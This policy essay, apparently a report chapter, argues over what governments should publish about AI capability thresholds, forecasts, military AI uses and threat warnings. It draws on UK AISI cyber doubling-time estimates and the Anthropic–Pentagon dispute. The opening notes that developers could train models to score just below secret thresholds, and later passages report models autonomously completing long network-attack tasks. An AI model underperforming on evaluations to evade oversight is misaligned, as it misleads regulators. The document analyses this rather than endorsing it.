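Officials have a stronger argument here. If a developer knew the exact score at which a model becomes "covered", it could train the model to score just below it or stop testing once the model reached it. A foreign service could learn which abilities the NSA considers dangerous, and perhaps which ones it thinks American networks can already withstand. Publication could also spoil the tests behind the threshold.

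The first of these dangers is smaller while participation is voluntary, because a developer that dislikes the review can stay out. It grows if being designated "covered" has consequences. After the order against Anthropic, a company could reasonably suspect that covered models will face restrictions later, which would give it a reason to keep its models below the threshold.

But a secret threshold makes it hard to tell whether the government treats companies equally. Suppose two developers have models with similar hacking ability, and only one model gets the label. Neither developer can tell whether the tests found a real difference or the government favoured one company. The framework lets developers ask about their own models, which helps them plan, but it doesn't let them compare their treatment with a rival's.

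An agency could describe the threshold in words and classify the rest. It might announce that a model is covered if it can take over a defended company network without human help, while keeping the cut-off score and test items secret. It could also publish the designation once the model is on sale. The senators' request fits this approach, since they wanted public standards and an unclassified answer but accepted a classified annex if necessary. Even Protect Democracy left the thresholds out of its lawsuit.

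### Secrecy about procedure

The common answer doesn't cover a review procedure, which sets out who decides, how long they have, what they may ask for and what a company can do if it disagrees.

TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports the White House's argument that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret because national-security tests could contain classified information. If the framework describes such a test, officials should remove that passage. The names of the trusted partners are also sensitive. The government says it derived them from confidential customer lists, and publishing them would show a criminal who wanted early access to a powerful model whom to attack. Officials might add that they need to be able to change a new procedure before they commit to it in public.

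Those reasons apply only to a few passages and a list of names. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing how many days a review takes or how a company can appeal. Officials had already gone through the framework with invited companies, so withholding it mainly keeps it from legislators, researchers and the companies that weren't invited.

Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that an excluded company can't find out why it was excluded. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, adds that the administration has a history of using regulatory power to play companies off against each other and has retaliated against AI firms. Even someone who trusts this administration should want published rules, because later administrations will inherit the framework.

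The senators also argued that customers who can't predict when Washington will restrict an American model may adopt Chinese models instead. Their evidence is thin. Part of it is that one Chinese company's share price roughly doubled after the order against Anthropic, but the price could have risen for other reasons. The effect is still plausible, and published rules would make restrictions easier to predict without revealing how any model performs.

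The government should therefore have been most willing to publish the procedure. It could have released the seven pages with any test descriptions blacked out, along with the criteria for choosing trusted partners and a short statement of its legal authority. It could still have withheld the partners' names.

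## Publishing forecasts of future capabilities

An institute's forecasts are harder to check than its test results. If it reports that a model took over a simulated network in six of ten attempts, another team can rerun the test. A prediction that anyone will be able to download such a model within a year can't be checked until the year has passed, and by then people may have acted on it.

Two competent teams can make different forecasts from the same test scores, because each has to judge whether recent progress will continue. Publishing a forecast can change what happens, since investors may buy shares in the companies expected to benefit and rival developers may work faster. It can also reveal what a government knows. If an institute that tests unreleased models suddenly predicted much faster progress, outsiders would guess that it had just seen an unusually capable model.

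### Reasons to publish and reasons to hold back

The best reason to publish forecasts is that they give people time to plan. A hospital that needs 18 months to replace old equipment should start before a model can attack that equipment, and a test showing that a model already can comes too late. Governments may also know things that hospitals can't find out. The Russian business magazine Inc. Russia reported on a letter from UK AISI to the prime minister, published on 30 November 2026. The institute warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models in-house for months before release, and may never release some of them.

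Publishing a forecast lets outsiders correct it. The UK Government Office for Science said in its 2023 paper *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* that it hoped readers would challenge its conclusions.

Publishing forecasts also creates a record that others can score. Suppose an institute gives a 70% chance that an open-weight model will complete the network attack by the end of 2027. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The institute would score 0.09 if such a model appeared by the deadline and 0.49 if none did. Readers can learn little about the institute's skill from one forecast, but thirty would give them a fair idea of how far to trust its percentages. Officials can score private forecasts too, but they can more easily forget a bad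 one that nobody else has seen.

But an official forecast can sound more certain than it is. In the same letter, UK AISI warned that using AI to develop AI could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. Part of its evidence was Anthropic's figure that Claude did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. The institute admitted that many of its figures came from developers' own assessments, and that it didn't know when or by how much progress would accelerate. Many people will forget these caveats when they remember the warning. The Government Office for Science pointed out in 2023 that AI companies need investors to believe in the power of their models, so a government should be careful about repeating company figures, because doing so lends them its authority.

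Market effects are easier to manage. Statistics offices announce in advance when they will release inflation figures, then give them to everybody at once. A testing institute could do the same with its forecasts.

Forecasts may also encourage a race. The US intelligence agencies' public threat assessment for 2026 concluded that China aims to replace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. An American developer could cite this to argue for fewer restrictions. Publishing this judgement probably did little extra harm, because China's government had announced a similar goal in 2017. Rivals would learn much more from a forecast based on a capability that no company has announced.

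Intelligence agencies also have to protect their sources. If an agency publishes a forecast that a Chinese laboratory will finish training a model in March, the laboratory will look for whoever revealed its schedule. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) describes what Senator Jim Banks wants a Pentagon committee to investigate, including who has most influence over AI in China and how the country protects its AI work. Publishing detailed answers could easily expose an informant or an intercepted conversation.

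An agency can often avoid exposing its sources by making its forecast less specific. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years", as Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reported. The warning exposes no source, but companies can't use it to decide which assumption to replace first.

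### Scenarios and paths to 2030

The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts in 2023 and wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030. The scenarios differ in what AI can do, who owns it, who has access to it, how well safety measures work, what the public thinks and how well countries get on. They were meant to help policymakers develop proposals that would work despite uncertainty about the future. For example, an official could check whether a planned law would work in each scenario.

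The office chose scenarios partly because it thought quantitative forecasts were of limited use. Such forecasts often overestimate or underestimate technological progress, and may leave out the effects of new laws or public resistance. The office's experts also disagreed widely about when the first artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would arrive. Their estimates ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never, and an average would have hidden that disagreement.

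Scenarios are hard to score, however. The paper also said that some people expected models to solve more complex mathematics, and by early 2026 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had reported that leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. The expectation was correct, but it specified no date or level of difficulty, so it could hardly have been wrong. The paper carries the label "Not a statement of government policy", which lets officials explore unwelcome possibilities without committing ministers to them.

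Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, describes three plausible paths for AI progress to 2030. Progress could slow or stop because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. This edition draws on scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. Over 100 experts took part, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. UK AISI provided much of the secretariat, but the writers had full control of the text and made no policy recommendations.

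A forecast that ranges from "stop" to "accelerate dramatically" won't tell a hospital what to buy, but it is still useful because it gives a cause for each departure from the current trend, and readers can look for signs of those causes. UK AISI's letter reports one such sign, the growing share of research that AI does at Anthropic. It also lists reasons why progress might slow, including shortages of computing power and new training data. A reader in December 2026 could therefore take the third path somewhat more seriously than in February without ruling out the first.

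### How UK AISI's doubling time changed

UK AISI's trend lines are much more precise. They use time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It limits each task to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable.

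The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, stated that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute internally estimated the doubling time at 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared.

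If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of

**2^(t/d)**

Eight months gives three doublings in two years, or 8 times. At 4.7 months there are about 5.1 doublings, or 34 times. Starting from 16 minutes, a model two years later could reliably do tasks of about two hours at the first rate and about nine hours at the second. (The factor describes the length of tasks, so it doesn't mean that attackers will do 34 times as much damage.)

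The choice of starting date may explain some of the change. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which tested tasks with ten security professionals. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months using data since 2019 and 5.7 months using data since 2024. AISI gives the starting date for its 4.7-month figure but not for its eight-month one, so readers can't tell how much of the revision came from better models.

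| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 8 times |
| UK AISI, February 2026, data since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 34 times |
| Lyptus, data since 2019 | 9.8 months | 5 times |
| Lyptus, data since 2024 | 5.7 months | 19 times |
| UK AISI's estimate from METR's software tests, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 52 times |

Then two models exceeded both of UK AISI's trends. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025. A planner extrapolating roughly from its 16 minutes would have expected models to reliably complete attack tasks that take an expert eight hours by about the end of 2028 at the first rate, or about August 2027 at the second. In May 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded every time on all of AISI's six tasks of eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did so on five of them, and on the sixth when AISI removed the token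 limit.

Six tasks are a small sample, and none takes longer than 12 hours, so the institute couldn't measure how far the two models exceeded the trend. The institute said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Without the token limit, models succeeded so often that the institute couldn't calculate a time horizon.

By December the institute had a harder test, a simulated company network called "Zero Energy" that took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours, the first time the institute used the test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute called progress since April "striking" and said there was currently no evidence that the acceleration would slow down. That lack of evidence doesn't show that growth will continue, and success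 on one undefended network doesn't provide a new doubling time.

The press had already treated the trend lines as predictions. In May the institute wrote that its curve was "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", but Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) called the old trends projections in its headline. The journalists' reading is understandable, because the institute says it tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare, and using a growth rate to prepare means extending it into the future. An official who publishes a trend line should assume that readers will use it as a forecast, and give them what they need to do that sensibly.

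### What a published forecast must state

UK AISI's experience suggests four requirements.

- The data window, meaning which models the forecasters used and from what date. Lyptus's two figures differ by a factor of more than three in growth over two years for this reason alone.
- A range, with an explanation of what it covers. UK AISI found that leaving out any single model moved its 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This looks narrow, but it means growth of between 28 and 58 times over two years. It also leaves out the chance that human experts were slower or faster than assumed, or that the next models would break the trend.
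- The date of the forecast and the date it looks ahead to. A doubling time without an end date can't turn out wrong, and a reader may extend it for ten years when the forecaster would trust it for one.
- The conditions for revision. An institute could promise a new estimate if two leading models in a row fall outside its range, or if models pass nearly all the longest tasks and the test can no longer measure progress.

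The May post meets the first requirement for the newer estimate and explains its uncertainties well. But it gives no conditions for revision, and the institute, which made the new estimate in February, did not explain it publicly until May. In the meantime, a company planning from the December press release would have used a doubling time almost twice as long as the institute's new estimate. When an agency replaces a published forecast internally, it should at least attach a note to the old one within days, even if the full explanation takes longer.

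### Forecasts that stay inside government

The US intelligence community began publishing long-range forecasts in a series called *Global Trends* in 1997. Every four or five years, a new report described how the world might change over the following 15 to 20 years. The series ended when Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, reorganised her office (ODNI). ODNI (2025) announced the reorganisation on 20 August 2025. Gabbard closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the reports, and rejected its draft of the 2025 edition.

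According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, the draft broke professional standards of analysis and promoted a political agenda contrary to the president's national-security priorities. The first objection, if true, is a good reason to correct the draft, but the second is a poor reason to suppress a forecast, because leaders need to hear about developments that could upset their priorities. The office gave no example of a faulty judgement, and outsiders can't look for one because the draft is unpublished. SAN's *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports that former officials gave the New York Times another explanation, that the draft's treatment of climate change got in the way of the administration's support for fossil fuels.

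Paul Pillar, a former intelligence officer, criticised the decision in QOSHE's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* and noted that earlier editions had raised the possibility of global pandemics. This is only modest evidence of forecasting skill, since a report that lists many possibilities over 20 years will probably get some right. But readers can check the old editions for misses too, which they can't do with the 2025 draft.

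The agencies still publish their yearly threat assessment. ODNI (2026) describes the latest one as part of its commitment to keeping Congress and the American people informed. The assessment includes some judgements about the future, such as the one about China and 2030, but it is about threats to the country, so it doesn't replace a broad public account of where AI and other changes might lead.

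Congress has ordered a new forecast from the Pentagon. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the yearly defence authorisation act, required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026. The committee must analyse where AI models are heading, including towards artificial general intelligence, and what adversaries may do with them. It must meet at least once every three months and report by 31 January 2027. The report must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

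In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public material by 30 June that showed whether the committee existed or had met. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce either, so this doesn't prove that it missed the deadline. But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it may meet only three or four times before the report is due. The committee then continues until the end of 2027 but doesn't have to publish an update, even though UK AISI's estimate nearly halved in three months.

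In October 2026, a White House task force decided to commission a different study, on AI risks, from the president's science advisers, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The announcement, as NDTV describes it, included no rule about publication.

The rule for the Pentagon's report is therefore a good model, and because it is in a statute, a secretary of defence can't simply cancel the report. But Congress didn't say what the unclassified part must contain, so the Pentagon could publish a few generalities and put every forecast in the annex. A better division would follow the committee's tasks. The committee can analyse the general direction of AI models largely from public test results, so that analysis belongs in the public part, with a data window, a range and dates. Its estimates of what a particular adversary will do, and when, are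 more likely to depend on intelligence sources, and those that do belong in the annex.

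## Publishing defence applications of AI

A defence ministry knows much more about the AI its forces already use than about what later models will do. But its potential enemies will read whatever it publishes, and a good description of a system can help them defeat it. The common answer is to describe military uses in general terms, but officials must still decide whether to publish or withhold at least six kinds of detail about each use.

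Suppose an army has software that searches drone video for enemy vehicles and recommends which ones to attack. An officer accepts or rejects each recommendation.

| Detail | Who gains from it | What an opponent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | Voters and legislators | Start looking for weaknesses |
| Its purpose | Legislators, lawyers, aid organisations | Hide or move whatever it looks for |
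| Rules and human control | Legislators, allies, the army's own troops | Exploit any delay the rules cause |
| Supplier and cost | Taxpayers, competing suppliers | Hack or infiltrate the supplier |
| Test results | Legislators, commanders, allied forces | Learn which tricks fool it |
| Operational limits | Troops, allies, civilians nearby | Attack in conditions where it fails |

The level of detail matters here too. An opponent can guess that the software is less reliable in poor visibility, but not the exact visibility at which it stops working.

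### Why an army would describe its own AI

The main argument for publishing defence uses of AI is that it supports democratic control of force, since legislators can't sensibly fund or restrict a use they have never heard of. Having a few committee members supervise secret systems on everyone's behalf is reasonable for technical details, but less so for decisions about who holds power.

In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Some of the powers he described may require legislation, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that, according to a memo of 30 November obtained by her publication,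 the secretary could "delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress didn't pass legislation. Congress would want to know about this option, and publishing it wouldn't help anyone defend against the drones.

Published rules also help people check whether a military follows the law of war. Because the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is public, anyone can spot a Pentagon official's mistake about it. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the official told reporters that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive in fact sets conditions for approving weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026)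 says means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it.

But a published rule doesn't show that anyone follows it. Human Rights Watch (2023) describes a briefing where somebody asked an official whether any weapon had ever gone through the review required by the directive's 2012 version. He replied that he couldn't comment on individual weapons, although he could have answered yes or no without naming one.

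Openness about safeguards can also reassure allies. In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how new rules on autonomous weapons would prevent friendly fire (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He also asked whether opponents might deliberately cause incidents with these weapons so that allies would stop hosting American forces or allowing them to use their airspace. An ally that already knows the safeguards is probably less likely to withdraw that access after an accident.

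A weapon can't deter an enemy that has never heard of it. A rival that knows nothing may also assume the worst. Soviet secrecy and boasting helped create American fears of a "missile gap" in the late 1950s, when the United States was in fact ahead. American officials have said that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. If those competitors reason the same way, either side's mistaken belief that the other is building them could lead both to do so.

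Rivals may dismiss a ministry's reassurances as propaganda. They are more likely to believe things they can check, such as a contract or an exercise with foreign observers, so a general statement that a system is safe and under human control won't achieve much by itself.

### What an opponent could do with the details

The strongest reason for secrecy is that test results could help an opponent develop countermeasures. Directive 3000.09 requires tests against "adaptive adversaries", and its definition of failure includes jamming, false signals and decoys. If testers do this properly, their report will list the tricks that worked. The army may need months to correct a weakness, and an opponent could exploit it in the meantime. This is a good reason to withhold detailed results, but not to withhold the fact that testing took place or a general summary of how it went.

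Describing a system's purpose can reveal its targets. If the army announced that its software looks for a particular mobile radar, an opponent would learn that the radar worries the army and that drones can probably see it. The army can avoid this by naming only a broad category of target, such as military vehicles.

Naming a supplier may reveal that the armed forces depend on it. An opponent could attack the one company that keeps an important system running, or plant an employee there. But secrecy hides the dependence from legislators, who could fund an alternative. An official can publish the supplier's name and tell only the defence committees which operations would stop if the supplier failed.

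### What American rules require

The United States publishes its general policy on autonomous weapons but very little about the weapons it approves. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the policy's 2023 revision, said one aim was for people inside and outside the Pentagon to understand the policy in the same way, according to Breaking Defense.

The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before troops use them. Lawyers must also review each weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, don't need the senior review, and neither do some defensive systems that an operator supervises. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The directive doesn't require the Pentagon to publish approvals, waivers or legal reviews.

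Congress receives more information. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees about changes to the directive within 30 days and explain them, and a newer law requires it to notify Congress of waivers. U.S. Congress' *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, part of the defence act for 2025, also requires a yearly report until 2029 listing the weapons that senior officials have approved, have refused or are reviewing, and those for which they waived the review.

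The report must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to publish it, although Congress did require publication of the unclassified part of the AI forecasting report. Despite the word "deployment" in its title, the law also doesn't require the Pentagon to report where the weapons are or how many there are. The first report was due by 31 December 2025. Almost three months later, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials hadn't publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed such weapons. The public can't tell why, since the lists may have been empty, late or in the annex.

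Office of Management and Budget guidance M-25-21 requires civilian agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, but exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from this requirement. The guidance also doesn't apply to AI in national security systems, which include those used for weapons, intelligence and military command. Exempting the whole Defense Department seems too broad. The military also uses AI for maintenance and supplies, as AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, and a list of ordinary office tools would rarely help an enemy.

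In October 2024, President Biden tried to fill part of this gap with National Security Memorandum 25. Its companion framework required national-security agencies to send the president's national security adviser a yearly inventory of their high-impact AI uses. The public wouldn't have seen these inventories, but someone outside each agency would have had them, and Congress could have asked for them.

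On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced that memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinds "associated guidance". That presumably includes the framework, and therefore the order to keep an inventory. The new memorandum calls for a policy on AI in national security systems with "reporting requirements", but doesn't specify who should receive the reports or whether they must list individual uses. Agencies may still have inventories they made before June.

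Trump's memorandum is public, but a classified annex is due within 90 days. It mentions publishing a security strategy and, "where appropriate", testing methods. Agencies must terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. They must report exceptions to two White House advisers, but the memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accuses the memorandum of paying lip service to constitutional rights. A reader can't judge how well agencies protect those rights without knowing what they use AI for.

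The memorandum also gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09. The press doesn't appear to have reported an update by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline. The memorandum doesn't require it to publish the new version, so it may also have issued one without making it public.

Congress is considering stricter rules. A Senate committee's draft would require systems to record how they select targets and would create a repository of failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Inspectors could use both, but people outside the Pentagon would learn of their contents only if they were published or reported to Congress. By mid-November, the House had passed its own defence bill, but the full Senate hadn't taken up the committee's version (Greenberg Traurig, 2026, *Defense Readout*). The bills expire on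 3 January 2027 if Congress doesn't agree on a final text.

### British policy

Britain also publishes its general rules. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Its 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, tells defence organisations how to put such principles into practice, for example by assessing ethical risks and making senior officers responsible for them. These duties apply mainly within the ministry and don't amount to a public register of systems or a routine report to Parliament on each one.

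Britain has a public register for other government software. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central departments to describe tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with people directly. A targeting tool used abroad may not meet either criterion. If it does, the ministry could still withhold details that would harm defence or national security, or in some cases the whole record, because the exemptions largely follow those in the Freedom of Information Act.

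The British scheme still suits ordinary military uses better than the American one. If the ministry used software to sort recruits' applications, for instance, it would need a reason to leave the tool out of the register.

### How the Anthropic dispute revealed contract terms

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Readers learned the suppliers and the maximum cost, but not what the military would do with the models or what the companies would permit. Most of that became public because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

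The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites Anthropic and press reports on how the US government used the company's Claude models. Anthropic said that national-security agencies used Claude for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Press reports said the military had used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. According to other reports, Anthropic asked about the military's use of Claude, and the Pentagon worried that the company might try to limit it.

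The Pentagon reportedly asked Anthropic and other companies to permit the use of their AI for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that current models weren't reliable enough to power such weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March, and by October it was asking a full appeals court to rehear its challenge to the designation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

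Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the directive's definitions entered the wider debate over Claude. The directive permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions, so "any lawful use" could include them, and Anthropic's limit was stricter than the government's own policy. Because the directive was public, readers could work this out without seeing any secret document.

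But this is a poor way to inform the public. The company and the Pentagon each had reason to describe the terms in its own favour. People also learned most about the supplier that refused, although the Pentagon had made the same request of others. A company that quietly accepts the government's terms gives journalists much less to report, and after what happened to Anthropic, other suppliers may hesitate to make a disagreement public.

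The Pentagon could reasonably argue that publishing such terms shows an opponent which supplier might refuse to help in a crisis, but keeping them secret wouldn't remove that weakness. The June memorandum addresses it more directly by telling agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system troops depend on. The government also hasn't been consistent about hiding its dependence on suppliers. Hegseth announced a transition of up to six months away from Anthropic's products, which gave any opponent a rough idea of how long replacing them would take.

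The Pentagon could have published two sentences about each contract, one on the permitted uses and one on the supplier's power to restrict or switch off the model. Congress could then have debated autonomous weapons before the dispute reached the courts.

### A public entry for a targeting-support system

Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, so it might not cover the vehicle-finding software. A House proposal would require guidelines for AI that supports target development or recommends attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Guidelines alone wouldn't create a public record, but an army could publish one like the following, in which all the details are invented.

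| Field | Public entry | What the army leaves out, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Ground forces have used the software since March 2026. | Units and locations, which would tell an opponent where it faces the software |
| Purpose | It finds possible military vehicles in drone video and recommends targets. It does not search for individual people. | Vehicle types and their priority, which would show an opponent what to hide first |
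| Human control | An officer checks each recommendation against a second source. The software cannot fire a weapon. | The usual time per check, because an opponent could use decoys to overwhelm the officers |
| Legal review | Lawyers approved this use in January 2026 and will review any major change. | Advice on particular attacks, which could reveal when troops may fire |
| Supplier and cost | Company A, $40 million over three years. | Data-centre locations and the effects of losing the supplier, which could guide an attack |
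| Contract terms | The supplier permits any lawful use except in fully autonomous weapons. It cannot switch the software off. | Nothing |
| Test results | The software wrongly recommended 30 of 1,000 civilian vehicles. Officers rejected 27 of them. | How often it missed military vehicles, and which decoys worked |
| Operational limits | It is less reliable in poor visibility, when officers must use other sources. | The exact conditions in which it fails |
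| Incidents | Two serious errors in six months. The army suspended use for nine days after the second. | Dates and places, until the operation ends |

The official should decide separately whether to publish each of the two error rates. Legislators need the rate for civilian vehicles to judge the danger to civilians. In the trial, the software flagged and the officer approved 3 of 1,000 civilian vehicles as targets. If the same rate applied to 50,000 civilian vehicles in a war zone, 150 would be approved as targets. Publishing the rate at which the software misses military vehicles would mainly help an opponent, by showing how well hiding works. Legislators need that rate too, but they can read it in a classified annex.

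An opponent could use the figure of 3 in 1,000 for propaganda. The army might also find the incidents embarrassing, but officials aren't allowed to classify information for that reason under American rules. A better objection is that a trial may not resemble war, so the entry should link to a short description of the test conditions.

Sometimes even the first field is too revealing. If the opponent doesn't know that drones can film its bases, an entry about software that analyses the video could alert it. The army should then send the full entry to the defence committees and name an event after which it will publish the entry, such as the opponent's discovery of the drones. In the meantime, it could publish the number of systems missing from its register so readers know the list is incomplete.

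## Publishing national-security threats

Attackers can read public warnings about them. If an agency names the flaw that a hostile group is using, power companies can fix it, but other groups also learn about it. The common solution is to describe threats in general terms. That works for a yearly assessment, but an engineer who has to protect a network immediately needs the product's name and version number.

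### Four kinds of warning

Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign group has used an AI model to find a flaw in power companies' control software. The agency could put what it knows into several documents.

| Document | What it should contain | What to leave out | When it should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assessment | Which threats are growing, how likely they are and over what period | Sources and attack methods | On a fixed schedule, and sooner if a main judgement changes |
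| Technical alert | Products at risk, signs of an attack and what to do | A working attack, and how the agency found out | As soon as defenders can act on it |
| Incident report | What happened, when, to which systems, and what investigators don't know yet | Flaws that are still open, and victims' personal data | A first notice within days, a full account later |
| Report of an unpatched vulnerability | Everything the software's maker needs to reproduce and repair the flaw | The agency's source | To the maker at once, to the public after the repair |

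A general assessment might state that foreign groups increasingly use AI to look for flaws in the power grid. This reveals very little, but engineers can't act on it. An alert could tell power companies to install version 4.2 of the affected software and check for logins from unfamiliar accounts, without explaining the attack or mentioning the group.

An alert can still endanger a source, because attackers who read it learn that somebody has noticed them. American intelligence reports therefore often have a "tearline", with a version below it that readers with less clearance may see. Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos* proposes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence send AI threat warnings to agencies and companies at several classification levels.

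Even a short alert can have a large effect. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), America's main civilian cyber-defence agency, keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are already exploiting. According to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a listing can now give federal agencies as little as three days to fix the flaw.

The usual practice for an unpatched flaw, according to the think tank CEPA, is to tell the maker, allow time for a patch and then publish. AI leaves less time for this. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) cites the security company Mandiant's finding that patches arrived an average of seven days after the attacks they were meant to stop. If attackers already know about the flaw, the agency should publish a temporary protection, such as switching off the affected feature,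 without waiting for the patch.

### Graded probabilities in Britain's assessment

In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a general assessment that combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and public material. Readers can't tell which judgement depends on which source, which protects the secret sources. The assessment names some broad types of attack but doesn't explain how to carry them out.

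It expresses its confidence in fixed terms, each of which British intelligence analysts tie to a range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability | One of the NCSC's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | AI will keep making parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient. |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI tools will give more states and other groups the ability to break into systems. |
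| Likely | 55–75% | Capable open-source models make it easier to build specialised tools for attack and defence. |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same. |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Somebody will develop fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish, by 2027. |
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. |

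This is much better than "may" or "could", which a reader can take to mean anything from 5% to 80%. The terms don't have universal definitions, though. American intelligence analysts use "unlikely" to mean 20–45%, so an official who copies an ally's judgement should also include the ally's scale.

Four of the NCSC's six key judgements open with a claim it calls "almost certain". These claims are probably right, but they would have been right in nearly any plausible future, so a planner learns more from the less certain judgements. The NCSC's January 2024 assessment had already opened with a similar claim, that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years.

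The centre's boldest judgement, about fully automated attacks, has held up the worst. The centre expected skilled humans to remain involved, but no human attacker directed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Whether that breach counts as a fully automated "advanced" attack depends on a definition the centre didn't give. If it does count, a forecast of 30% would get a Brier score of 0.49, which is poor, though events with a 30% probability happen fairly often. The centre could have made the judgement easier to score by describing what kind of attack would count.

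### AI in the American threat assessment

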